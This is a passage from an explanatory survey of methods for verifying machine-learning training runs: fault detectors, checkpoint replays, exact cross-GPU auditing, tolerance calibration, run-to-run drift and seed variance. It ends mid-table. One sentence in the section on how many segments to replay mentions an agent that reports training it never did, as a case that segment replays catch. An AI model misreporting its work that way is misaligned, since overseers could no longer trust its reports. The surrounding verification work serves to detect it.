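Recomputing every step would double the compute needed for training. Monitoring a few statistics and recomputing only the steps that look wrong takes less. Altenbernd and colleagues tested this approach on language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each model on a single GPU with fixed seeds and deliberately flipped bits during matrix multiplications.

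Their detector looks for a sudden change in *R*, a measure of how much the optimizer changes the weights at one step. The program calculates the typical (root-mean-square) change within each group of weights, and *R* is the largest of these values. It raises an alarm if

Δ*R* > *μ* / (*α* × √Δ*G*)

Here Δ*R* is the size of the change in *R* since the previous step, and *μ* is its average during the early "warm-up" phase of training. Δ*G* is the rise in the gradient norm, and *α*, which the team set to 0.05, controls the sensitivity.

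A large jump in the gradient norm makes the detector more sensitive. If the norm rises from 2 to 3, Δ*G* is 1 and the threshold is *μ*/0.05, or 20 times the usual change. If it rises from 2 to 102, Δ*G* is 100 and the threshold is only twice the usual change. If the norm doesn't rise, the formula can't raise an alarm, however much *R* changes. A separate rule raises an alarm whenever the norm is infinite or not a number.

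After an alarm, the program recomputes the step from the same weights and data. On sound hardware, Δ*R* comes out the same, which means the alarm was false. If the original step was corrupted, the new value will probably differ, and training continues from the recomputed step.

The team trained each model for 10,000 steps and injected a fault about once every 100 steps. Each fault lasted one to five steps. The table shows the final loss, where lower is better.

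| Training run | 60 million parameters | 350 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Faults, no detector | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Faults, suspect steps recomputed | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. The detector slowed training by roughly 1% and raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs. With a higher *α*, it caught more faults but caused more needless recomputation. The team made the faults far more frequent than real ones and chose types that do the most harm. It also switched the faults off during recomputation, so the test doesn't show what happens when a defective chip fails again on the second attempt.

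In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) monitor more of the computation. They found that errors in a model's queries and keys, the values that determine which earlier tokens it attends to, barely disturb the loss at first but do lasting damage. TrainSDC therefore computes queries and keys twice at every step and requires 128-bit fingerprints of the results to match exactly. For other parts of the forward pass, it measures how much selected layers amplify or shrink their input, and raises an alarm if one GPU differs too much from the rest. After an alarm, the program discards the gradients and repeats the step. During the backward pass, it rescales the gradients so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it, but doesn't check for errors.

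The amplification check needs a threshold, which Xia and colleagues set by multiplying the largest deviations during 100 sound steps by a coefficient. The full rule also adjusts to recent steps. They tried several coefficients on 200 other sound steps and on 96 faults per model, half with 10 corrupted values and half with 100,000.

| Coefficient | Llama 3.2-1B: false alarms in 200 steps | Llama 3.2-1B: small / large faults detected | Qwen3-0.6B: false alarms in 200 steps | Qwen3-0.6B: small / large faults detected |
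|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33 | 100% / 100% | 17 | 15% / 67% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 35% / 85% | 0 | 15% / 67% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 35% / 85% | 0 | 15% / 67% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 35% / 85% | 0 | 15% / 67% |

The coefficient was set to 2.5, the lowest value that gave no false alarms for either model. Zero alarms in 200 steps is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, so a longer test was necessary. It produced one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps, or 0.06%. Together with the fingerprints, the check detected 71% of forward-pass faults in the Llama model and 63% in the Qwen model. When a fault corrupted only 10 values, the detection rates were 43% and 41%. The fingerprints detected every error in the queries and keys, so all the missed faults were elsewhere.

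Xia and colleagues report that the whole system slowed training by 1.65% for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen and left the final loss close to that of fault-free training. They also tested Altenbernd and colleagues' detector on the same faults. It slowed training by 11% to 12% and, for small faults, removed only about 40% of the damage to the final loss. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and uses a different kind of fault, but it suggests that the 1% overhead and near-complete recovery may not hold in other set-ups.

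False alarms matter little in either system, because a program handles each one by repeating a single step. At TrainSDC's measured rate, a run of 100,000 steps would have about 61 false alarms and repeat as many steps. If the program also compares each repeated step with the original, people need to look only at the mismatches.

### Why approximate replays must be short

When training isn't bit-exact, a replay can still check a record, but only over a short stretch. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that anyone who trains a model should save regular checkpoints and record which data they used between them. A checker restores one checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next and measures the reproduction error, which is the distance between the replayed weights and the recorded ones:

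*ε* = ‖*W*′ − *W*‖

The bars denote the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two sets of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each weight.

This number is hard to interpret alone, so Jia and colleagues divide it by a reference distance, the distance between two models trained separately with the same method but different starting weights and data order. A result near 0 means the replay almost matched the record, and a result near 1 means it ended about as far from the record as a separately trained model would.

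They tested this on an image classifier that trained for 78,000 steps. Replaying one step gave an error of about 0.001, while replaying the whole run gave 0.955, even with the same starting weights and data order. Deterministic software settings reduced the whole-run error only to 0.569. These settings also lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and brought no such improvement for a larger classifier.

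The error grows because each step adds a little rounding noise and the next step builds on the result. After a full run, the replayed weights are almost as far from the record as those of an unrelated model, so no tolerance can accept one and reject the other. Replaying short segments keeps the error well below the distance to an unrelated model. Jia and colleagues set the tolerance between the largest error in sound replays and that reference distance, and recommend calibrating it for the hardware, model, data, segment length and training settings. Errors were still well below 1 when checkpoints were saved about once per pass through the data, or every 390 steps.

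However, the reference distance is a coarse measure. Suppose two unrelated models are 100 units apart and the weights move by 0.5 units during a segment. An error of 0.4 units is only 0.4% of the reference distance, but it is 80% of the distance the weights moved. A tolerance of 1% of the reference distance would accept this error, even though the replay did not reproduce most of the segment's change in the weights. Srivastava and colleagues also cite several studies in which false training records passed such comparisons, so a match is evidence that a record is genuine, but not proof.

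### Exact replays on different chips

Srivastava and colleagues avoid the need for a tolerance by removing the rounding differences between GPUs. In their method, a trainer runs the original training and an auditor repeats it on another type of GPU. Both calculate in a more precise number format than the model needs, such as 64 bits for a 32-bit model, and round the result after each operation. The two GPUs' results usually differ only in the extra digits, which the rounding removes.

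The exceptions are results close to a rounding boundary. Suppose the programs round to two decimal places, and the trainer's GPU calculates 0.12499 while the auditor's calculates 0.12501. The first rounds to 0.12 and the second to 0.13. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer's program records that it rounded down, and the auditor's program follows that record and rounds down too.

The trainer's program records a rounding direction only when a value is close enough to a rounding boundary that the two GPUs could round to different results. Copying the direction for every value would introduce errors. For example, if the trainer's GPU calculates 0.12001 and the auditor's calculates 0.11999, both round to 0.12, but the trainer's rounds down and the auditor's rounds up. Copying the trainer's direction would round the auditor's value down to 0.11.

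With this method, the team got identical weights on three types of GPU for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Rounding without the recorded directions did not prevent the models from diverging. The auditor's program needed to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step.

The method can also find where two runs first diverged with few comparisons. The trainer and the auditor each arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a tree, where each higher entry is a hash of the two below it. If the top entries match, all the checkpoints match. If not, the trainer and auditor follow the first mismatch down the tree, halving the remaining range at each level. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten levels are enough to find the first one that differs.

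Recording the directions made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed record took about 20 megabytes per step for the language model and 96 for the image model, so ten thousand steps would need about 200 gigabytes and one terabyte, respectively. The trainer has to use the method from the start, so the method can't help with a run that has already finished without it. The team did not test it on training spread across many GPUs.

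### Checking random segments against a tolerance

For training that is only approximately repeatable, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a complete procedure. A verifier, who has trained a model of their own with the same recipe, checks another scientist's run as follows:

1. The scientist divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, they record a full checkpoint at the start, the data batches used and the weights at the end. They commit to these records by publishing a hash of them after each pass through the data, so that later changes would be detectable.
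2. After the scientist has committed the whole run, the verifier picks ten segments at random.
3. The verifier checks the records against the published hashes, restores each starting checkpoint and repeats the 50 steps with the same batches.
4. For each segment, the verifier divides the distance between the replayed and recorded end points by the distance the weights moved during the replay.
5. The verifier rejects the run if the largest of these errors exceeds the tolerance.

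With starting weights *w*, recorded end weights *w*′ and replayed end weights *ŵ*, the error is

*e* = ‖*ŵ* − *w*′‖ / ‖*ŵ* − *w*‖

The verifier calibrates the tolerance *δ* by replaying segments of their own run and multiplying the largest error by a safety margin of 10. The tolerance is never less than 0.0001.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, which start at (1.00, 2.00). The recorded end point is (1.03, 1.96), and the replay ends at (1.0301, 1.9601). The end points are 0.00014 apart and the replay moved the weights by 0.05, so the error is 0.00014 / 0.05, or about 0.003. If the largest error in the verifier's own segments was 0.005, the tolerance is 0.05 and the segment passes. If the recorded end point were (1.01, 1.99) instead, the error would be 0.72 and the segment would fail.

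SciCheck also has a statistical check that doesn't need checkpoints. It compares the scientist's gradients with those from the verifier's own run, mainly through a quantity called the effective signal. If the entries of a gradient have average *ḡ* and standard deviation *σ*, the effective signal is

*η* = *ḡ*² / (*ḡ*² + *σ*²)

The denominator is the average of the squared entries, so reversing the sign of a random share *s* of the entries doesn't change it. But the reversal multiplies the average of the entries themselves by about 1 − 2*s*, so *η* falls to about (1 − 2*s*)² of its normal value. That is 64% with 10% of signs reversed and 16% with 30% reversed. The check rejects a run if its average *η* is below 40% of the verifier's.

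Nguyen and colleagues tested the procedure on three types of small model with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters: a basic classifier for physics data, a convolutional network (CNN) for photographs and an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct images. They introduced three classes of fault: reversing the signs of some gradient entries at every step, corrupting some of the training data, and skipping part of the training and fabricating the record for it. The table shows how often the full procedure rejected each kind of run.

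| Run | Physics classifier | CNN | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs reversed (10%, 30% or 50%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Data corrupted (10%, 30% or 50%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% fabricated | 62% | 53% | 69% |
| 30% fabricated | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 50% fabricated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Honest | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |

The overall F1 scores were 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976. F1 combines missed faults and false alarms in one number:

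F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of faulty runs rejected, FP the number of honest runs rejected and FN the number of faulty runs accepted. Each test compared 5 faulty runs with 15 honest ones, so rejecting everything would give an F1 of 10/(10 + 15), or 0.40. If faulty runs were much rarer, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a lower F1.

Nearly all of the success came from replaying segments. Replays alone did as well as the full procedure for two of the models and slightly better for the CNN, where the statistical check added false alarms. Even with thresholds tuned for each type of model, the statistical check alone reached F1 scores of only 0.43 to 0.61 and barely distinguished fabricated runs from honest ones. It may still be useful when a run has no checkpoints, especially for detecting widespread sign errors.

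The CNN was harder to check because some of its GPU operations were not repeatable. Its tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across verifiers, so the largest error in their own honest segments ranged from 0.005 to 0.084. At a tolerance of 0.84, a replay can end far from the recorded weights and still pass. One partly fabricated segment with an error of 0.58 passed because the verifier's tolerance was 0.65.

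A verifier can also set the tolerance too low if their own run has unusually little noise. Replays falsely rejected 3% of honest CNN runs, but these false rejections disappeared when part of the experiment was repeated with newly trained verifier models. Calibrating on several runs should make the tolerance less dependent on any one run. Using deterministic operations where they exist would help more, because less noise allows a tighter tolerance.

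### How many segments to replay

A check of random segments can miss a fault simply because none of the chosen segments contains it. If a share *s* of the segments is faulty, one random segment is sound with probability 1 − *s*, and *k* segments are all sound with probability of about (1 − *s*)ᵏ. The chance of picking at least one faulty segment is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

With ten segments, this gives 65% for a run that is 10% fabricated, 97% for one that is 30% fabricated and 99.9% for one that is 50% fabricated. The results in the table are close to these figures, except for the CNN at 10%. Of the 22 CNN runs that passed at that level, 21 passed because none of the ten chosen segments was faulty. That happened more often than expected, apparently by chance.

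To find the number of segments needed for a 95% chance of detection at *s* = 0.1, set the chance of a miss to at most 5%:

0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.05

*k* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

So 29 segments are enough. If 1% of the segments are faulty, the same calculation gives 299. When the verifier never picks the same segment twice, the formula slightly understates the chance of checking at least one faulty segment. In a run of 100 segments with 10 faulty ones, checking 29 gives a 97% chance.

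The formula assumes that every faulty segment fails the check. If each one fails with probability *p*, the chance of detection is about 1 − (1 − *s* × *p*)ᵏ. At *s* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, the verifier needs 59 segments instead of 29. The formula also assumes that the verifier chooses segments at random and that the scientist can't know which ones before committing the whole run.

Checking more segments also raises the false alarm rate. If a sound segment fails with probability *f*, independently of the others, an honest run fails with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. Checking ten segments rejected 3% of honest CNN runs, which implies an *f* of about 0.3%. At that rate, checking 29 segments would reject about 8% of honest runs. A verifier who checks more segments may have to recalibrate the tolerance, which could reduce *p*.

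Replaying random segments is a poor way to find a single hardware error. If only one of a run's 100 segments contains a fault, replaying 29 of them gives a 29% chance of including it. Silent data corruption that occurs once in two weeks calls for checks at every step, such as gradient comparisons or a detector that triggers recomputation. Replaying random segments works better for faults that affect much of a run, such as a wrong data file, a changed setting or an agent that reports training it never did.

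In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model once. The verifier's own reference run took most of that time, while replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The verifier can reuse the reference run to check another scientist's run of the same recipe, so the average time per check falls quickly. A team that already has a trusted run of the recipe can calibrate the tolerance on it and then only has to run the replays. The results come from models with at most 500,000 parameters, so anyone applying the method to a large language model has to measure the tolerance and false alarm rate again.

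## How far training drifts after a restart

A short replay can stay close to the record even when rounding varies, but Jia and colleagues found that a long one can end almost as far from it as a separately trained model. Both sets of weights may work equally well, so this distance doesn't mean that anything went wrong. After a long rerun, the person checking has to compare how the models behave, and needs to know how much behavior varies between sound runs.

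### How one weight changes a whole run

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They fixed all randomness but changed one starting weight in the second run by the smallest amount its number format allows (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). After three epochs (passes through the training data), one model was 41% accurate and the other 31%. By the end of training, both had reached about 90%.

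They repeated this with 100 models, changing a randomly chosen weight in each. On average, two of these models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. The figure was 10.7% when the starting weights, the data order, the random edits to training images and the GPU's rounding all varied, and 10.5% when only the rounding varied. A small language model showed the same pattern, with 17.7% disagreement after one-bit changes and 17.4% when all the sources of randomness varied.

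Any one source of noise is enough to produce nearly the full spread, so their effects don't add together. Fixing the seed but not controlling rounding therefore does little to reduce the spread in a long run, and only bit-exact training prevents the drift. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained a billion-parameter language model twice from its original seed. The new models behaved only slightly more like the original than models trained from other seeds did.

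A model with a single weight shows how a tiny difference can grow. At each step, the optimizer subtracts the learning rate *η* times the slope of the loss. If two copies differ by *d*, and the slope changes at a rate *h* (the curvature), their difference after one step is

*d*′ = (1 − *η* × *h*) × *d*

In a valley with *h* = 2 and *η* = 0.1, the difference shrinks by 20% at every step. On a hilltop with *h* = −0.5, it grows by 5% at every step, so after 200 steps it is about 17,000 times larger. It also grows in a very steep valley, where each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last.

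The loss of a linear model never curves downward, and with a suitable learning rate the differences between runs die out. Summers and Dinneen found that one-bit changes never altered a single test prediction of a linear model, but the drift returned when they added one hidden layer. The formula doesn't predict how far two real runs will drift apart, because the curvature changes as the weights move.

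### Measuring sensitivity during training

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how sensitivity changes over a training run. Their spawn-and-perturb experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network until step *t*.
2. Make two copies and slightly change the weights of one.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same data, in the same order, using deterministic arithmetic.
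4. Measure how different the two final networks are.

Without the change in step 2, the copies ended up identical, so any gap between them came from that change. In an earlier version of the experiment, Frankle and colleagues gave the two copies different random noise from step *t* onwards. That is closer to an ordinary rerun, but it doesn't separate the network's sensitivity from the effect of the continuing noise.

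The main measure of the gap is the loss barrier, which shows whether the two networks have reached the same region of low loss. To calculate it, a program mixes the two sets of weights, *W* and *W*′, in different proportions and measures the loss ℓ of each mixture. The barrier is the largest value, over all proportions *α* between 0 and 1, of

ℓ(*αW* + (1 − *α*)*W*′) − *α*ℓ(*W*) − (1 − *α*)ℓ(*W*′)

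Suppose the two networks have losses of 0.12 and 0.14, which average 0.13. If the loss peaks at 0.90 for an equal mixture of their weights, the barrier is 0.90 − 0.13 = 0.77, so the networks have reached separate regions. If no mixture has a higher loss than the average of the two networks' losses, weighted in the same proportions, the barrier is zero. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity, and it means averaging the two networks' weights does no harm. Kwok and colleagues tried 11 evenly spaced proportions for each pair, so they could have missed a narrow peak between two of them.

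For an image classifier trained from scratch, changing one weight at the start was enough to create a barrier, even though the change was far smaller than ordinary rounding noise. Changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, only a very large change, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and using a wider, shallower network each reduced this sensitivity, but combining them did not eliminate it.

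Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained models, which have already been through a long first stage of training on general data, were far more stable during fine-tuning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a pre-trained image model on CIFAR-10 and changed its weights near the start. A change of 0.001% of the usual starting size left the two final networks 39.4 units apart, and a change of 1% left them 40.4 units apart. Neither change produced a barrier. The distance between the final weights therefore gave almost no indication of how large the original change was or whether the networks had reached different solutions.

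More pre-training did not always lower the barriers. When the team fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, the version with the most pre-training had the highest barriers on two of five tasks. Later checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, also had higher barriers after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The team suspects that long pre-training can fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but did not test this.

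Scores can differ even when the barrier is low. Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let the randomness vary. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the randomness differed from the start, and the spread shrank only gradually as the identical period was lengthened. A single small change may fade, but a rerun with a new seed adds more differences at every step.

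### Some checkpoints are noisier than others

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They took ten checkpoints from a 5,000-step pre-training run of a 77-million-parameter model, made a copy of each with the weights changed by about one part in 100,000, and trained the original and the changed copy on the same data.

The checkpoint at step 2,000 was very sensitive to the change. After only 200 more steps, the two copies disagreed on the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. On one set of 200 questions, 28 answers changed, but accuracy stayed at exactly 56% because as many answers became correct as became wrong. At step 4,000, the same change had little effect.

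The table shows the results after 1,000 further steps. The last column gives averages across several checkpoints and kinds of change for a pre-trained 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model.

| Comparison of the two copies | Small model, from step 2,000 | Small model, from step 4,000 | OLMo model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely next token differs | about 27% | 1–1.5% | 2.3% |
| Texts generated at temperature 0 are identical | 0% | 75% | 64% |
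| Benchmark answers are unchanged | 87% | 99% | about 99% |

The average loss hardly changed in any of these cases, because most of the changes were swaps between nearly tied tokens.

Sensitivity did not decline steadily during training. In two further runs with other seeds, the checkpoints Liu and colleagues identified as sensitive were at steps 1,500 and 3,500. The learning rate explained much of the difference between checkpoints. In the first run, its correlation with how far the copies' updates diverged was 0.98. A checkpoint from a period with a high learning rate is therefore likely to be noisier, but a correlation across ten checkpoints of one run is too little evidence to set a threshold. The team's sensitivity score did not consistently improve on simple predictors such as the learning rate.

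Changing the optimizer's running records instead of the weights had about as large an effect. Training can therefore drift about as far after a restart that restores the weights exactly but rounds or resets these records.

Changing the data had an even larger effect. In a variant of the OLMo experiment with a different optimizer, copies trained on different data differed on 8.7% of next-token predictions after 1,000 steps, compared with at most 1.9% after small changes to the saved state. In the small model, changing only the order of the data moved the average loss by about 0.5, compared with less than 0.06 for small changes to the state.

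The noise floor depends on where a run restarts and what varies afterwards. Calibration runs should therefore start from the same checkpoint as the rerun, train for the same number of steps and vary the same things. If the rerun reshuffles the data, for example, the calibration runs should too.

Suppose complete retrainings of the coding model have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but restarts from one late checkpoint have a standard deviation of 0.6. A restart that scores two points below the average of its calibration runs is more than three standard deviations low and deserves investigation. Measured against the complete retrainings, it would be only 1.3 standard deviations low and would pass as noise. Calibrating at a stable checkpoint and restarting from a sensitive one causes the opposite problem, false alarms.

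Liu and colleagues reduced the drift itself by slowing and damping the small model's training during its most sensitive periods. This cut the disagreement on next tokens after 200 steps from 35.7% to 0.83%, but it also raised the final loss from 3.92 to 4.03, which is a large increase to accept for a more repeatable run.

### How much of the spread comes from the test

Runs that disagree on many individual test examples may still be equally good overall. Jordan (2023) studied this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. He first confirmed that training is sensitive to tiny changes by multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the changed and unchanged models disagreed on 5.14% of test images, while models trained with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. In short training runs, changing the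 one weight had less effect than changing the seed.

He then trained 60,000 models at each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. At the longest, 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half to find out whether the lucky models were really better. The quarter of models that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage came almost entirely from luck with particular images.

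We would expect this if each run's errors were independent, meaning that getting one image wrong did not make a model more likely to get another wrong. For example, of the 60,000 models, 36.2% classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 36.2% × 60.7%, or 21.97%, would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%.

Let *ε*ᵢ be the share of runs that get item *i* wrong, and *n* the number of items in the test. If errors are independent, the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the test score is

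*s*²(predicted) = (1/*n*²) × Σ *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ)

An item adds nothing to the sum if every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong, and it adds the maximum, 0.25, if half of the runs get it wrong. For the 64-epoch models, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149.

Any variance beyond the prediction is a sign that some models really are better than others. Jordan proved that the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar items, can be estimated as

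*s*²(true) = *n*/(*n* − 1) × (*s*²(observed) − *s*²(predicted))

For the 64-epoch models, this gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points. Nearly all the spread in their scores came from the limited size of the test.

The same calculation works for the coding model. Suppose that, across many retrainings, it always solves 90 of the 500 problems, never solves 250, and solves each of the other 160 half of the time. Its average score is 34%. The per-problem variances add up to 160 × 0.25 = 40, so the predicted variance of the score is 40/500², or 0.00016, which gives a standard deviation of 1.26 points. If the observed standard deviation is 1.5 points, the true accuracy varies by about √(1.5² − 1.26²), or 0.8 points. In this invented example, most of the variance comes from the test, but the retrained models also differ in quality.

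The estimate is the difference between two uncertain numbers, so with few runs it is unreliable and can even be negative. With ten runs, the observed standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, which is too much to distinguish 1.5 from 1.26 in the example. Estimating each *ε*ᵢ from only *R* runs also makes the predicted variance slightly too small. Multiplying it by *R*/(*R* − 1) corrects this.

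For questions with two possible answers, Jordan derived a shortcut that needs only the average error rate *e*:

*s* ≈ √(*e* / (2*n*))

A test of 500 such questions with a 20% error rate should have a standard deviation of about √(0.2/1,000), or 1.4 points. The shortcut closely matched the results on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. It assumes that true accuracy hardly varies between runs, and that the share of runs choosing a label matches, on average, how often that label is correct. For example, of the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% should be cats.

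### When retrained models really differ

Jordan also found cases where some runs produce better models than others. The table compares the observed spread with the estimated spread in true accuracy, both as standard deviations in percentage points. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and the BERT models learned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Training | Test accuracy | True accuracy |
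|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuning | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Fine-tuning BERT-large was unstable, and test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points between seeds. In such cases, a low score may well mean that the run produced a worse model. Very short training and too high a learning rate had a similar effect. Doubling the best learning rate for CIFAR-10 raised the observed standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy rose fivefold.

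The other exception was test data that differed from the training data. When Jordan tested the same 1,000 ImageNet models on sketches instead of photographs, the standard deviation of their true accuracy rose from 0.034 to 0.257 points. Models that are equally good on data like their training data can therefore differ on other data, which matters for a coding model if the test problems are unlike those it trained on.

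### What counts as a warning sign

After a long rerun that isn't bit-exact, different weights are expected, and different answers to individual questions are common. A shift in average behaviour on fresh data needs explaining if it is larger than the shifts between sound restarts from the same checkpoint. The data should be fresh because a score on a familiar test may partly reflect luck on borderline questions, especially if someone chose the run for its high score. If the coding model's two-point gap persists on several thousand new problems, luck on the original 500 can't explain it. The retrained model may be worse, either because training is unstable or because something went wrong.

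The experiments showing that weights and individual answers drift include language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The finding that sensitivity fades within the first 0.5% of training comes from small image classifiers, but Liu and colleagues found sensitive checkpoints much later in the training of a language model. Jordan tested his account of test-set noise only on image classifiers and BERT. Before relying on it for a large language model, a team can repeat his split-half test on its own calibration runs. If the runs that do well on one half of the questions also do well on the other, the models really differ in quality.

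## Measuring seed variance in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

The drift experiments used fixed training data, which does not change as the weights diverge. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become its training data, so an early difference between two runs also changes what each one learns from next. Fine-tuning normally uses fixed data, but some fine-tuning runs have varied about as much as reinforcement learning runs. The only direct way to measure the noise floor in either case is to repeat the whole procedure with several seeds. Most teams can do only a few such runs, so their estimates of the noise floor are very uncertain.

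### How one lucky answer changes the training data

In reinforcement learning for language models, a program gives the model a problem, samples several answers, scores them and adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Many current methods compare each answer only with the other answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers get the same score. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a mathematics run with a 32-billion-parameter model in which the training loss was zero on 70% of steps, but the model learned steadily from the rest.

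Suppose the coding model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts, using a method it rarely tries, and gets eight attempts per step. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If one attempt succeeds, the update makes that method more likely. If the success rate rose to 10%, the chance of at least one success in the next eight attempts would be 57%. In a run without that first success, the chance stays at 34%. Two runs with identical starting weights can therefore learn the method at very different times, and one may never learn it.

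*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists further sources of variation, including the starting weights, random events in the environment, the actions an agent tries while exploring, and the order in which training reuses stored experience. Most of these also affect which data the model sees next.

### Ten identical runs that looked different

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how misleading a few runs can be. They trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. A standard significance test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence that the two groups had been trained differently.

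The exact p-value deserves some caution because it comes from a test averaged over the whole of training. Ten runs can also be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so even with a sound test, up to about one in five sets of ten runs would contain a split this extreme (126 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.2). Still, using five runs per group did not prevent a false difference. Henderson and colleagues also noted that papers often averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best of several.

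Differences in software were at least as large. On the same robot, with the same network size, three implementations of the algorithm earned average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors (the uncertainty of each average) of 140, 317 and 256. Repeating an experiment with a different implementation therefore tests the software as well as the seed, and calibration runs from the original software can't show how much of a gap is noise.

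### Combining scores from many tasks

Reinforcement learning researchers often test an algorithm on dozens of tasks with only a few runs on each. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) criticized the habit of comparing average or median scores across tasks without stating how uncertain those scores are. They ran each algorithm 100 times on Atari 100k, a set of video games that an agent must learn from very little play, and found that the median score needed about 50 to 100 runs to become reliable, far more than most papers report.

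They recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of all the scores. To calculate it, a program pools the scores from every run on every task, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Suppose an algorithm has four runs on each of two games, scored so that 0 means random play and 1 means human level:

0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 6.0

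The ordinary average is 1.4, which is higher than seven of the eight scores. Dropping the lowest two and the highest two leaves 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so the IQM is 0.8. One extreme run can't distort the IQM, which also uses more of the data than the median does.

The stratified bootstrap estimates how uncertain the IQM is:

1. For each game, draw as many scores as there are runs, at random, from that game's own scores. The same score can come up more than once.
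2. Pool the drawn scores and calculate their IQM.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

"Stratified" means that the program draws separately for each game, so every game always contributes the same number of scores.

The bootstrap works poorly with very few runs because it can only reuse the scores it has. With three runs on one task, the chance that all three draws pick the lowest score is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% the method cuts off at each end, so the interval for the average stretches from the lowest score to the highest. The true average lies outside this range whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it. If scores are spread symmetrically, this happens a quarter of the time, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. Pooling many tasks helps, but Agarwal and colleagues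 found that intervals based on three runs were too narrow.

The IQM can also hide failures when someone is checking a rerun. If one run in five collapses on a task, the collapsed runs are all in the lowest quarter, so the IQM for that task excludes them. This may be acceptable when comparing algorithms, but those runs matter most when deciding whether a restart went wrong. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) also uses performance profiles, which keep failed runs visible by showing the share of runs that score above each possible value.

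### What a few more runs can show

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons because it assumes little about how the scores are distributed. The price is that it usually needs more runs to give a tight interval. When the scores are roughly bell-shaped, Student's t interval is a good alternative. For *n* runs with average *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, it is

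*x̄* ± *t* × *s* / √*n*

The multiplier *t* is large when there are few runs, because *s* is then uncertain too.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) measured how quickly such intervals narrow in practice. CRAX is a set of simulated robot tasks in which an agent must earn rewards while keeping a safety cost below a limit. The researchers trained with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and calculated the half-width of the 95% interval (the number after the ± sign) as a percentage of the average score. The table compares their results with the t formula.

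| Runs | *t* | Half-width from the formula | Half-width in CRAX |
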